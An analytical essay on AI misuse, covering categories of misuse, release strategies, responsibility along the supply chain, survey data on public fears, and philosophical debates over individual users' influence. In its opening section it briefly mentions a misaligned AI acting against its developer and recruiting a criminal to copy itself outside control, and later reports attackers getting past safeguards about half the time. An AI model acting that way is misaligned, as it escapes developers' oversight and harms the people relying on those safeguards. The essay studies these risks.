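# AI misuse and how much individual users and developers can do about it

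## What misuse is and who could prevent it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to harm others. A scammer who clones a young man's voice to ask his grandmother for money misuses AI, and so does a police ministry that uses face recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd. In both cases a person intends the harm, but AI can also cause harm that no person intends.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, as when a hacker has a model help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which acts against its developer's intent and in some sense "knows" that it does. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because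 it has no information that the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and no one party could have prevented the harm by acting differently. These categories overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it outside its developer's control.

Shah and colleagues count a use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes. That excludes cases where a developer knowingly sells a model for repression, which customers and employees have every reason to care about. The wider definition, without this condition, is therefore better for asking what these groups can influence.

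Solving misalignment would not solve misuse and could make it worse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches could in principle avoid this. Their argument concerns future artificial general intelligence, but the distinction between misalignment and misuse applies to any chatbot.

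### The main kinds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which more than 100 experts review evidence published before December 2025, covers most of the familiar kinds of AI misuse.

- Fraud: criminals imitate voices and faces to trick people into sending money, and some executives have authorised transfers of millions.
- Cyberattack: intruders use models to find software flaws and write malicious code, and in November 2025 one developer reported an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work.
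- Sexual image abuse: people turn ordinary photographs of someone, usually a woman or girl, into pornography; in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that somebody had made such images of them.
- Influence operations: political actors generate propaganda and false personas to shift opinion, though AI companies' investigations had found little evidence that people widely shared the results.
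- Surveillance: a state or other organisation uses AI to sift mass-collected data and track or profile people.
- Weapons: someone seeks a model's help with a biological, chemical or other weapon, a possibility that several developers could not rule out for novices using their 2025 models, and so they added safeguards.

Some of these kinds of misuse have been counted much better than others. Most of the evidence on fraud and fake images comes from incident databases and journalism, and embarrassed victims often keep quiet.

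### Where the worry came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report with 26 authors, grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It predicts three changes. AI would make existing attacks cheaper, so more people could carry out more of them against more targets. It would make possible some attacks that humans could not practically perform. It would also make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. The report's usual example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for one particular victim. Writing these messages had always taken attackers time, but automation would let them send many without tailoring each one less carefully.

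They asked policymakers to work with technical researchers, and asked the researchers to let possible misuse influence what they worked on and to warn others when they could foresee harm. They did not cover mass unemployment or a "race to the bottom" on safety among competitors who mean no harm. Leaving out the race was reasonable for a report on malice, but it meant the report did not consider one reason why a well-meaning supplier might fail to prevent malicious use.

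On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited "concerns about malicious applications" and withheld the full model, releasing a much smaller one. In all, it released four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the risks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats this staged release as one method among several and recounts the debate it started. The same survey describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers in 2022, planning to release the model itself later, but the model leaked to the public 12 days after the hosted launch.

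### The chain from developer to victim

Between the people who build a model and the people whom somebody hurts with it stand several others, and each has different means.

The developer is the first party able to prevent misuse and has the most ways to do it. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, restrict the strongest abilities to vetted customers and ban abusers. Its refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans are called safeguards. The developer usually also publishes an acceptable use policy, which lists uses forbidden to customers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers layering these measures so that one may catch what another misses. They needed the layers, since in tests reported that year, sophisticated attackers given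 ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

The next parties who could prevent misuse are those that distribute or modify the model, such as a website that hosts models for download or a firm that builds an app on another company's system. Distributors can take down versions altered for abuse, and app makers can add filters and set their own licence terms. European law sometimes moves the developer's duties to these parties. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as summarised in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one can count as its provider, though the original provider must still cooperate.

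Users can choose a supplier, refuse to do harm and report abuse by others. The AI Act gives duties to a "deployer", meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority, but it exempts personal, non-professional use. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, count a lone person who makes a revenge deepfake as a personal user. The Act's deployer duties therefore don't apply to some of the people most clearly guilty of misuse, so other laws have to cover them.

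Victims can report misuse and, where the law allows, sue. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats an AI system as a product and its provider as the manufacturer, so a victim can hold more companies liable than before. Legislatures can change everyone else's incentives at once. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

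No developer, deployer or user sees the whole chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that deployers often have less technical skill than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. It adds that users know best what they will do with the system but may know nothing of flaws introduced earlier. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns against leaving the risk with the last party to handle the system, pointing out that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto users who lacked practical control.

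Experts mostly hold developers and governments responsible for addressing AI risks, rather than users. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panellists give ratings, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel rated how responsible different groups are for addressing 24 AI risks on a five-point scale. Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Users and affected members of the public scored "moderate" at most, although the panel judged these two groups the most vulnerable. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

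This is informed opinion, and it doesn't isolate who could prevent misuse, because the rating combined three things: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A 5 for developers might mean that they could stop misuse, or only that they ought to try.

### Hosted models, open weights and what a model adds

How much a developer can do depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers send requests to it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch, limit or end each customer's use. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Some hosted services fall in between, letting customers retrain the model for their own purposes without giving them the weights. Downstream use is whatever happens to a model or its output after it leaves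 the developer's control. Toh and Jain (2026) stress in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once the weights are public, a developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw the copies.

Open release does not by itself show how much harm a model adds. Uplift is how much better one person does at a task with AI than with other available means, such as an internet search. Marginal risk is the harm to society that a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a marginal risk test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk in most of them.

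Most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add relative to closed ones.

Even a good measurement of marginal risk can mislead if the baseline changes with each release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases can add up over successive releases. In a hypothetical case where each of ten releases raises some risk by 5% over the one before, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up 63% higher.

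The most common reason to expect a small marginal risk is substitution, in which a blocked user, a lost customer or a refused contract goes to another supplier. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple formula for this. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and a given group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to that group, releasing it adds, on average, *q*·e^(−λt) to what the group would otherwise have at that date.

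For sophisticated adversaries, Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years for a substitute. After one year, about 61% of them would have one, and release would add only 39% of the model's value to them. For opportunists with no other route, λ is close to zero, and release gives them nearly all of the model's value. These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best release policy changes with them. Even if the numbers change, there is still reason to consider each group separately, because a restriction that barely slows a state agency may stop a bored teenager.

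### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, if a hosted model had one billion users and one in a million of them wanted to do serious harm, there would be 1,000 would-be attackers.

Suppose 1,000 of a model's users want to use it for attacks. If one harmless user is disturbed by this and closes their account, there are still 1,000 would-be attackers. If the supplier then adds safeguards that stop 900 of them, the other 100 still succeed. If half of the 900 then find an unprotected model elsewhere, another 450 succeed, for a total of 550.

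The same sum in general form is

successes = N × [(1 − b) + b × s]

where N is the number of would-be attackers, b the share that the supplier blocks and s the share of those blocked who find a substitute. Here N is 1,000, b is 0.9 and s is 0.5.

What one user does, what that user's supplier does and what all suppliers together allow affect different parts of this formula. A harmless user who leaves does not change N, because N never included that user. Reporting a real attacker might lower N by one. Otherwise, a harmless user can affect the result only through somebody else, such as a supplier that tightens its safeguards because customers object. According to the inefficacy argument, a person has no reason to abstain if abstaining would not change the outcome, but whether that follows depends on philosophy as well as arithmetic.

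The supplier controls b, but its own records would overstate the effect of its safeguards. They would show 900 people stopped, when the number of successful attackers had fallen by only 450. The safeguards would prevent all 900 attacks if nobody who was blocked found another model (s = 0), and none if everybody did (s = 1).

No single supplier controls s, the share of blocked users who find a substitute, because it depends on every other model they can reach. At these values, lowering s also reduces successes more than raising the blocking rate does. Successes start at 550. They fall to 505 if the supplier raises its blocking rate from 90% to 99%, which is hard to engineer, and to 460 if s drops from 50% to 40% instead.

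The example is too simple because it counts all attackers alike and treats every unblocked attempt as a success that AI made possible. Some of the 1,000 would succeed without AI, and others would fail even with it. If Commey is right about who finds substitutes, the 450 who go elsewhere will include most of the skilled and well-funded attackers, and the 450 who give up will be mainly casual. Stopping casual attackers gives little reassurance about weapons capable of mass killing, but they may be most of the problem with fake nude pictures of classmates.

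## Surveys of fear and of felt control

Surveys can measure how many people fear AI misuse, but not how common it is. The share ranges from about 6% to somewhere under half, largely because pollsters ask in different ways.

### How many people fear misuse

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. Anthropic invited everyone with an account, and Claude conducted the interviews. It first asked what users would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in any way "contrary to your vision or what you value". Users answered in their own words, and Claude then sorted their worries into categories. Malicious use came eighth, raised by 13.0% of users. Unreliable answers came first at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%.

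That category is narrower than misuse as a whole because it covers hacking, scams and weapons, while Anthropic counted surveillance and privacy (13.1%) and misinformation, including deepfakes (13.6%), separately. One person could raise several worries, so the share who raised at least one of these three could be anywhere from about 14%, if the same people raised all three, to 39.7%, if nobody raised more than one. Some worries about privacy or misinformation also don't involve anyone who means harm, so the share who raised misuse in the wider sense is between about 13% and 40%.

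Meanwhile, 11.7% of the users worried that AI is too restricted and refuses legitimate requests. A developer that listened to its users would hear almost as many complaints about safeguards as about malicious use.

Anthropic (2026) also paid for a survey of the general public, the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64% of them, becoming unable to think without AI 56%, and misinformation 52%.

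Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue". Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people, and no harm outside the top three worried a majority, so each of these kinds of misuse must have worried between 25% and 50%. TokenFeed's *Americans fear AI will take their jobs and then their thoughts*, a machine-written news summary, puts rogue AI last at 27%, which would raise the lower bound to 27%.

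A later poll had similar results. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

Misuse also comes up when Americans explain their views in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 people from April to August 2025, lists malicious use by bad actors, inaccurate information and too little regulation as the three main reasons people give for calling AI unsafe. In April 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American volunteers what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. "Misuse and harm prevention" was one of 13 themes in their answers,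 and only existential risk and environmental damage drew more negative comments. That theme also covered self-harm and the protection of children who talk to chatbots, so not all of it concerned misuse.

The lowest figure comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center from 9 to 15 June 2025. Pew asked the 57% who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high for their main reason. Of this group, 11% named nefarious uses such as crime, which is about 6% of all adults, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. The control category covers more than rogue AI, since one man in it wrote that society would be too slow to regulate the technology, so the result does not necessarily contradict the other polls.

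### Why the figures differ

People mention far fewer fears when they aren't prompted. Existential risk, for example, came up in 6.7% of the interviews with Claude users, but 73% of Americans expressed concern when Quinnipiac asked directly about human survival. The two samples also differ, so question format can't explain the whole gap.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used both formats. It surveyed 960 US adults in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read about someone using a fictional chatbot. Some had to imagine what could go wrong, and they rarely thought of malicious use. Others read about something that did go wrong, such as a newspaper writer having the chatbot invent a fatal train accident. Participants generally found failures caused by users more likely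 than other kinds, but these failures included cheating and carelessness as well as malice.

The 13.0% is therefore probably closer to the share of people who already have misuse in mind, and the 25–50% to the share who worry about it once reminded. Li and colleagues note a weakness in their design: most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which may have made it harder to see users as the danger.

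The surveys also differ in what they count. Pew asked people for the main reason behind their rating, and only if they had rated the risks as high or low. The Claude interviews counted every worry a person raised, an average of 2.3 each. The Public Record counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so its figures combine mild worry with severe worry.

Answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. In that survey, 48.6% said AI was mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% said it was that risky for themselves. For example, someone may feel safe from scams but still expect their neighbours to fall for them.

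Finally, Claude users aren't typical of the public, because they have already found AI useful enough to keep using it. In the Public Record, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and this group worried less than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. If so, a survey of users will tend to understate how much the public worries.

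Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells Claude and benefits if people seem to value AI and support the policies it proposes. In the interviews, Anthropic chose the questions, and Claude asked them and classified the answers. Some people may be reluctant to criticise a company to its own chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have led people to dwell on the positive. The Public Record is less open to this objection because YouGov did the fieldwork and weighted the sample to match the population, but Anthropic still used the results in its announcement to promote its policy proposals. These concerns don't make the figures false, and Quinnipiac, which doesn't sell a chatbot, also found more fear of people misusing AI than of AI itself.

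### Whom people trust and what they want done

Only 15% of Americans in the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. When Anthropic asked what should happen to make AI serve humanity's interests, 47% included legal liability for harm among their top three measures, 44% included putting safety ahead of growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing AI development. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly meets the demand for liability.

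In the same survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Other polls also find strong demand for regulation:

- In March 2026, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little.
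- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults from July 2026, in which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

But many of the people who want the government to act doubt that it will do so well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so the answers probably reflect trust in whoever holds office as well as trust in regulation.

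Pew also asked about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% of respondents had little or none, the same share as in 2024.

Li and colleagues asked 960 participants, in an open-ended question, who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Governments and regulators came up in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%. Only 11.6% mentioned the people who use AI, and 7.1% the general public. Of the participants, 29.5% wanted several groups to share the work. The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed also gave users less responsibility than developers and governments.

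Participants wanted users to check a chatbot's answers and not rely on it too much. This protects people from the chatbot's mistakes but does nothing to stop someone else's scam. Those who mentioned the general public said its job was to hold companies and governments to account.

These percentages may not hold for the whole country, because 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey from earlier that year. Li and colleagues also cite a survey by David and colleagues in which US adults assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. The public may therefore expect more of individuals than the 11.6% suggests.

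Some people may not separate the company from its product. In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, 65.3% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. A chatbot can't be fined or imprisoned, so at least some of these people may have been thinking of its maker.

### Control over one's own life and influence over others

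In Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, 57% of adults said they had "not too much" control, or none, over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, and 17% were comfortable with the control they had. A year later, Pew asked a similar question about medicine, and *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that many people think they have little say over whether their doctor uses AI and would like more.

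These figures measure how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives, not whether they feel powerless against misuse. Someone who uses no AI may feel fully in control of it and still be unable to stop a stranger from cloning their daughter's voice. Conversely, an engineer who builds safeguards at an AI company may prevent thousands of scams a year and have no say over whether her insurer uses AI to assess her claims.

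Another of Pew's questions comes closer to misuse. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, while 53% had little or no confidence that they could. People who can spot a fake are harder to deceive, so their confidence partly reflects whether they feel able to protect themselves, but it doesn't show whether they think they can stop anyone from making fakes.

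None of these surveys asks people whether their own choices affect what others do with AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closest, asking participants how far testing an AI system can "prevent its use for harmful purposes". But testing is mostly up to developers, so a person could have great faith in it and still think users can do nothing.

A pollster could easily ask people directly how likely they think misuse would be to fall if they cancelled a subscription, reported an abusive account or complained to a company, and then ask the same about 100,000 people doing so together. Comparing the answers would show whether people think individuals are powerless only when they act alone or expect even a large group to achieve nothing.

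## Arguments about whether one party's restraint makes a difference

Cancelling one chatbot subscription would probably prevent no misuse, but a person may still have a reason to cancel. Philosophers were debating this kind of question about voting, eating meat and driving long before chatbots existed. Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, traces the debate to Anthony Downs, who in 1957 described the paradox that people vote although one vote almost never decides an election. Jonathan Glover and M. J. Scott-Taggart took up the "no difference argument" in moral philosophy in 1975.

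### The inefficacy argument

The best-known recent version of this argument is about a man who drives a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday afternoon just for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, goes through the moral principles that might forbid this and concludes that none of them obliges an individual to cut emissions.

1. People have an obligation not to cause harm to others.
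2. Climate change will do the same damage whether or not this man takes his drive, and his drive would do no damage by itself.
3. An act that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm causes it only if something singles the act out, such as an intention to harm or the fact that the act is unusual.
4. Driving is ordinary and the man means no harm, so his drive does not cause the harms of climate change.
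5. No other defensible principle forbids the drive.
6. So he has no obligation to stay at home.

Premise 3 deals with cases where an unnecessary act is obviously wrong. Suppose five people are pushing a car with a passenger inside off a cliff, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in isn't needed but still harms the passenger, because joining in is unusual and the sixth person intends the result. Premise 5 rules out, among others, the principle that nobody should belong to a group whose acts together cause harm. Against that principle, Sinnott-Armstrong imagines an airport where everyone talks so loudly that some passengers miss their flights. He thinks one more person who talks loudly does nothing wrong if the others will go on talking anyway.

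The argument applies to an AI user at least as well as to a driver. Scammers who clone voices with a company's AI will clone just as many whether or not a schoolteacher uses that company's chatbot to plan lessons. Her use is ordinary, and she intends no harm.

The conclusion denies only an obligation, and a person can have a reason to do something without being obliged to. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, separate their claim from more radical ones and limit it to "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks individuals have an obligation to get governments to act, and he would rather people enjoyed the Sunday drive while campaigning to make it illegal.

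This last view is hard to reconcile with the argument. One letter to a legislator is very unlikely to change a law, so if a negligible effect excuses the driver, it seems to excuse the citizen who never writes. Anyone who wants to keep the political duty needs to show either that small chances matter or that the duty doesn't depend on effects.

### Small chances of large effects

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan take the first of these routes. All three are consequentialists, meaning that they judge acts by their results. They use the example of buying chicken. A farm won't raise one fewer bird when one customer stops buying, but at some point a fall in demand must lead the industry to cut production. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes Singer's version, in which one new vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds. Singer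 considers this as good as sparing ten birds for certain.

The same sum works for an AI company. If the company changes course for every 100,000 customers it loses, and nobody knows how many have left since the last change, one cancellation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the whole change. Suppose that the change is a set of safeguards that cuts successful attacks from 1,000 to 550. The expected effect of one cancellation is then

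(1 / 100,000) × 450 = 0.0045 attacks prevented

or one attack for about every 222 cancellations. This is also the average effect, since 100,000 people who leave prevent 450 attacks between them. The size of the threshold affects the average but gives no separate excuse: a customer's chance of being decisive is small because the group is large, and what the decisive customer achieves is correspondingly large.

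Part of the reply is logically sound. If a company would not change its conduct after zero cancellations but would after 100,000, then one cancellation along the way must tip the decision. If the reply has a flaw, it is the assumption that each customer is equally likely to make that cancellation.

### Slack, noise and thresholds

In Budolfson's counterexample, a man called Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Each month he prints 20,000, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so the 18,001st sale would cause 5,000 extra T-shirts. By Singer's reasoning, a buyer should expect to cause about one extra T-shirt. But a buyer who knows Richard's sales history knows that he will almost certainly not come near that threshold.

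The average can be very misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, wide enough that about one month in twenty falls outside the usual range. The chance that one purchase is decisive is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 T-shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 of a T-shirt, far below the reply's estimate of about one.

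Real supply chains have slack too. Supermarkets throw out meat or sell it for dog food, and ranchers who lease grazing land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of small changes in the price of beef. Budolfson stresses that the amount of slack matters less than its reliability. If each stage reliably has some slack, the chance that the effect of one purchase passes through every stage quickly becomes tiny. *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) reviews the evidence on food and reaches a similar view, that one person's purchases probably make no direct difference, though there may still be less direct reasons to be vegetarian.

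People cancel AI subscriptions for many reasons unrelated to misuse, such as the end of a school term, a shortage of money or a rival's better model. If someone cancels over misuse without saying why, even a company that watches its cancellations closely would not know from this to tighten its safeguards.

Still, Budolfson's objection depends on the evidence, which sometimes supports Singer's argument. If a company gives way at 100,000 cancellations and usually loses 10,000 customers a month, one more cancellation hardly matters. But if a boycott is under way and the total could be anything from 50,000 to 150,000, with every number equally likely, one person's chance of making the difference really is about 1 in 100,000. A campaign such as QuitGPT, which asks people to leave ChatGPT together, can therefore give each participant a better reason to leave than they would have alone.

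*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds a reply to Budolfson. The inefficacy argument looks paradoxical because it seems to imply that each person has no reason to do something that everyone together ought to do. But a buffer that absorbs one person's cancellation may also absorb a few thousand. If it does, those few thousand people have no more reason to cancel, as far as results go, than one person had, and for a consequentialist their cancelling is just a bad plan. There is a paradox only if a group is large enough to get past the buffer and yet none of its members has a reason to join. But when it is in real doubt whether enough people will join, each of them has some chance of making a difference.

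Some cases may not involve a threshold. Francis describes an example adapted from Kagan in which thousands of factories release a pollutant that spreads evenly over the world, so that no one breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Kagan says each molecule does a minute harm. The philosopher Julia Nefsky points out that one factory's molecules have the same effect whatever the other factories do. If it were the only factory, nobody would fall ill, and it would be odd to accuse the owner of anything. One user's chats, added to the vast amount of text used to train a model, are more like the molecule than like the 18,001st T-shirt.

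### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky herself argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a woman who sees her vote for Hillary Clinton as real progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't think it could decide the election. If challenged, the woman is likely to fall back on other reasons for voting, such as civic duty. Nefsky thinks her original view was right.

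On this account, an act can help bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might still not happen partly because too few people act that way. In an example from Derek Parfit, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and each of many helpers can pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, and none of them could notice the difference that one pint makes to his share. But pouring a pint helps them as long as they might still go thirsty because too few people pour.

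For AI misuse, this test is harder to pass than it sounds. A complaint about a company's safeguards helps if the company might tighten them but might also fail to do so because too few people complain. If the company ignores its customers, or if a new law will require the change next month anyway, the complaint is superfluous on Nefsky's account too. Her account gives people who act together a reason they can state without exaggerating their influence, but it doesn't justify every action.

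Other philosophers doubt that Nefsky has solved the problem. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out three conditions that a solution must meet by Nefsky's own standards and argues that her account fails them. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* also replies to her, and its title asks a fair question. If the men will get the same relief either way, it is hard to see why a person should care whether a pint counts as "help". Nefsky's view describes how people think about voting better than Singer's does, but it is less clear that it gives a reason to act to somebody who had none.

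### Complicity and shared responsibility

Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for a harm if they intentionally take part in it, even if it would have happened without them. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives the example of the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where one airman more or fewer would not have changed the number of dead. Yet something would be wrong with an airman who said he didn't care because he had no effect on that number. He has a lasting connection to the firestorm that someone who stayed home in Iowa lacks, and it calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace.

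Kutz's principle applies only to people who take part intentionally. The airmen shared an aim, and each knew that his flight contributed to it. A teacher who uses a chatbot to plan lessons shares no aim with a scammer who uses it to write to pensioners, so the principle doesn't make her complicit in the scam. It applies more clearly to an engineer who works on face recognition that his company knowingly sells to a police force that hunts dissidents. He is part of the project, and it is no defence that a colleague could have written the same code.

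One could still argue that the teacher is complicit because she pays the company. Budolfson thinks that inefficacy weakens this argument too, because if the effect of one chicken purchase is lost in the supply chain, it doesn't benefit the factory farm, and so the buyer doesn't support the farm. This reply is weaker for AI, since a subscriber usually pays the developer directly and the developer benefits from the payment. It remains doubtful whether the money changes what the developer does about misuse.

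*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) summarises Iris Marion Young's "social connection model", a broader account of responsibility that she developed from the case of sweatshops. The usual liability model assigns responsibility for past damage to whoever caused it. Under that model, a shopper can plead ignorance, a manager can point to the competition, and a poor state can say that it would lose the factories if it enforced its laws. Young keeps liability but adds a forward-looking responsibility, under which everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a duty to work with others to change them. How much each person must do depends on their position and power. Even the victims share this duty, since they know the conditions best and have the most reason to organise.

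Buddeberg applies this to AI. Most of her evidence is about people in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare training data on short contracts, for very low pay and under constant surveillance. She also mentions the lack of adequate safeguards against dangerous and sometimes criminal uses of language models, and extends shared responsibility to the physical threats from military AI. In her view, users also have a responsibility as citizens to take part in public debate about the rules and keep up the pressure on companies and legislators. She concedes that the political climate gives little reason for optimism, but holds that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success.

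Young's model suits the structural parts of the misuse problem better than it suits individual wrongs. A man who makes a fake nude of his former girlfriend commits an ordinary wrong, and ordinary liability deals with it. The problem becomes structural when the app he used is free, its maker has no reason to add filters, and the victim can't get the picture taken down. Young would ask users to help change those conditions by pressing for better rules, which they can do without cancelling a subscription. This duty holds whatever the odds of success, so it leaves open the empirical question of whether the pressure will work.

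De Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, asks whether a single university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI because of the energy it consumes, the labour behind it or the risk to privacy. He thinks that arguments about making a difference and about complicity are both weak when used against generative AI. Companies train general-purpose models for everyone, he argues, and would continue to do so if one university withdrew. He adds that the complicity argument would also rule out computers and servers, since they contain minerals that often come from exploitative and polluting mines, and a university that refused everything with harmful origins could hardly teach.

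He doesn't discuss misuse, but his second reply easily applies to it. Criminals use telephones, email and banks, so a rule against using any service that fraudsters also use would forbid ordinary activities such as paying bills. The reply is a good objection to a general ban of this kind. It is much weaker against a modest rule, such as choosing the supplier with better safeguards when two products are about equally useful, because people can follow that rule and still use these services.

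De Fine Licht is more hopeful about joint action. AI companies want universities as customers and as a source of staff, so universities that acted together might push them to improve. He thinks this gives universities a responsibility to work against exploitation, even though they have no strong reason to ban the tools.

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) worry that moral pressure on users does damage. They argue that public debate has limited room, so talk of individual virtue tends to crowd out talk of regulation. They point to research on how people discuss climate change, and to chatbots that carry a small warning to check important facts while presenting errors in a confident tone. They still value voluntary restraint, and they don't excuse people who misuse AI. Their evidence for crowding out comes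 from outside AI, so the effect may be smaller for AI. The survey by Li and colleagues gives no sign that the public has forgotten about regulation, since Americans named governments and companies about four times as often as users when asked who should deal with AI's harms.

### How far the comparison with meat and emissions holds

Most of these arguments come from cases in which every act adds a little to the harm. For example, a Sunday drive puts carbon dioxide into the air, and buying a chicken adds one to the number sold. Both sides agree that such acts add to the harm, but they dispute whether so small an amount matters.

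The argument that tiny contributions count does not apply to harmless AI users, because they add no misuse. They are linked to misuse only indirectly, through the money they pay, the data they supply and the example they set.

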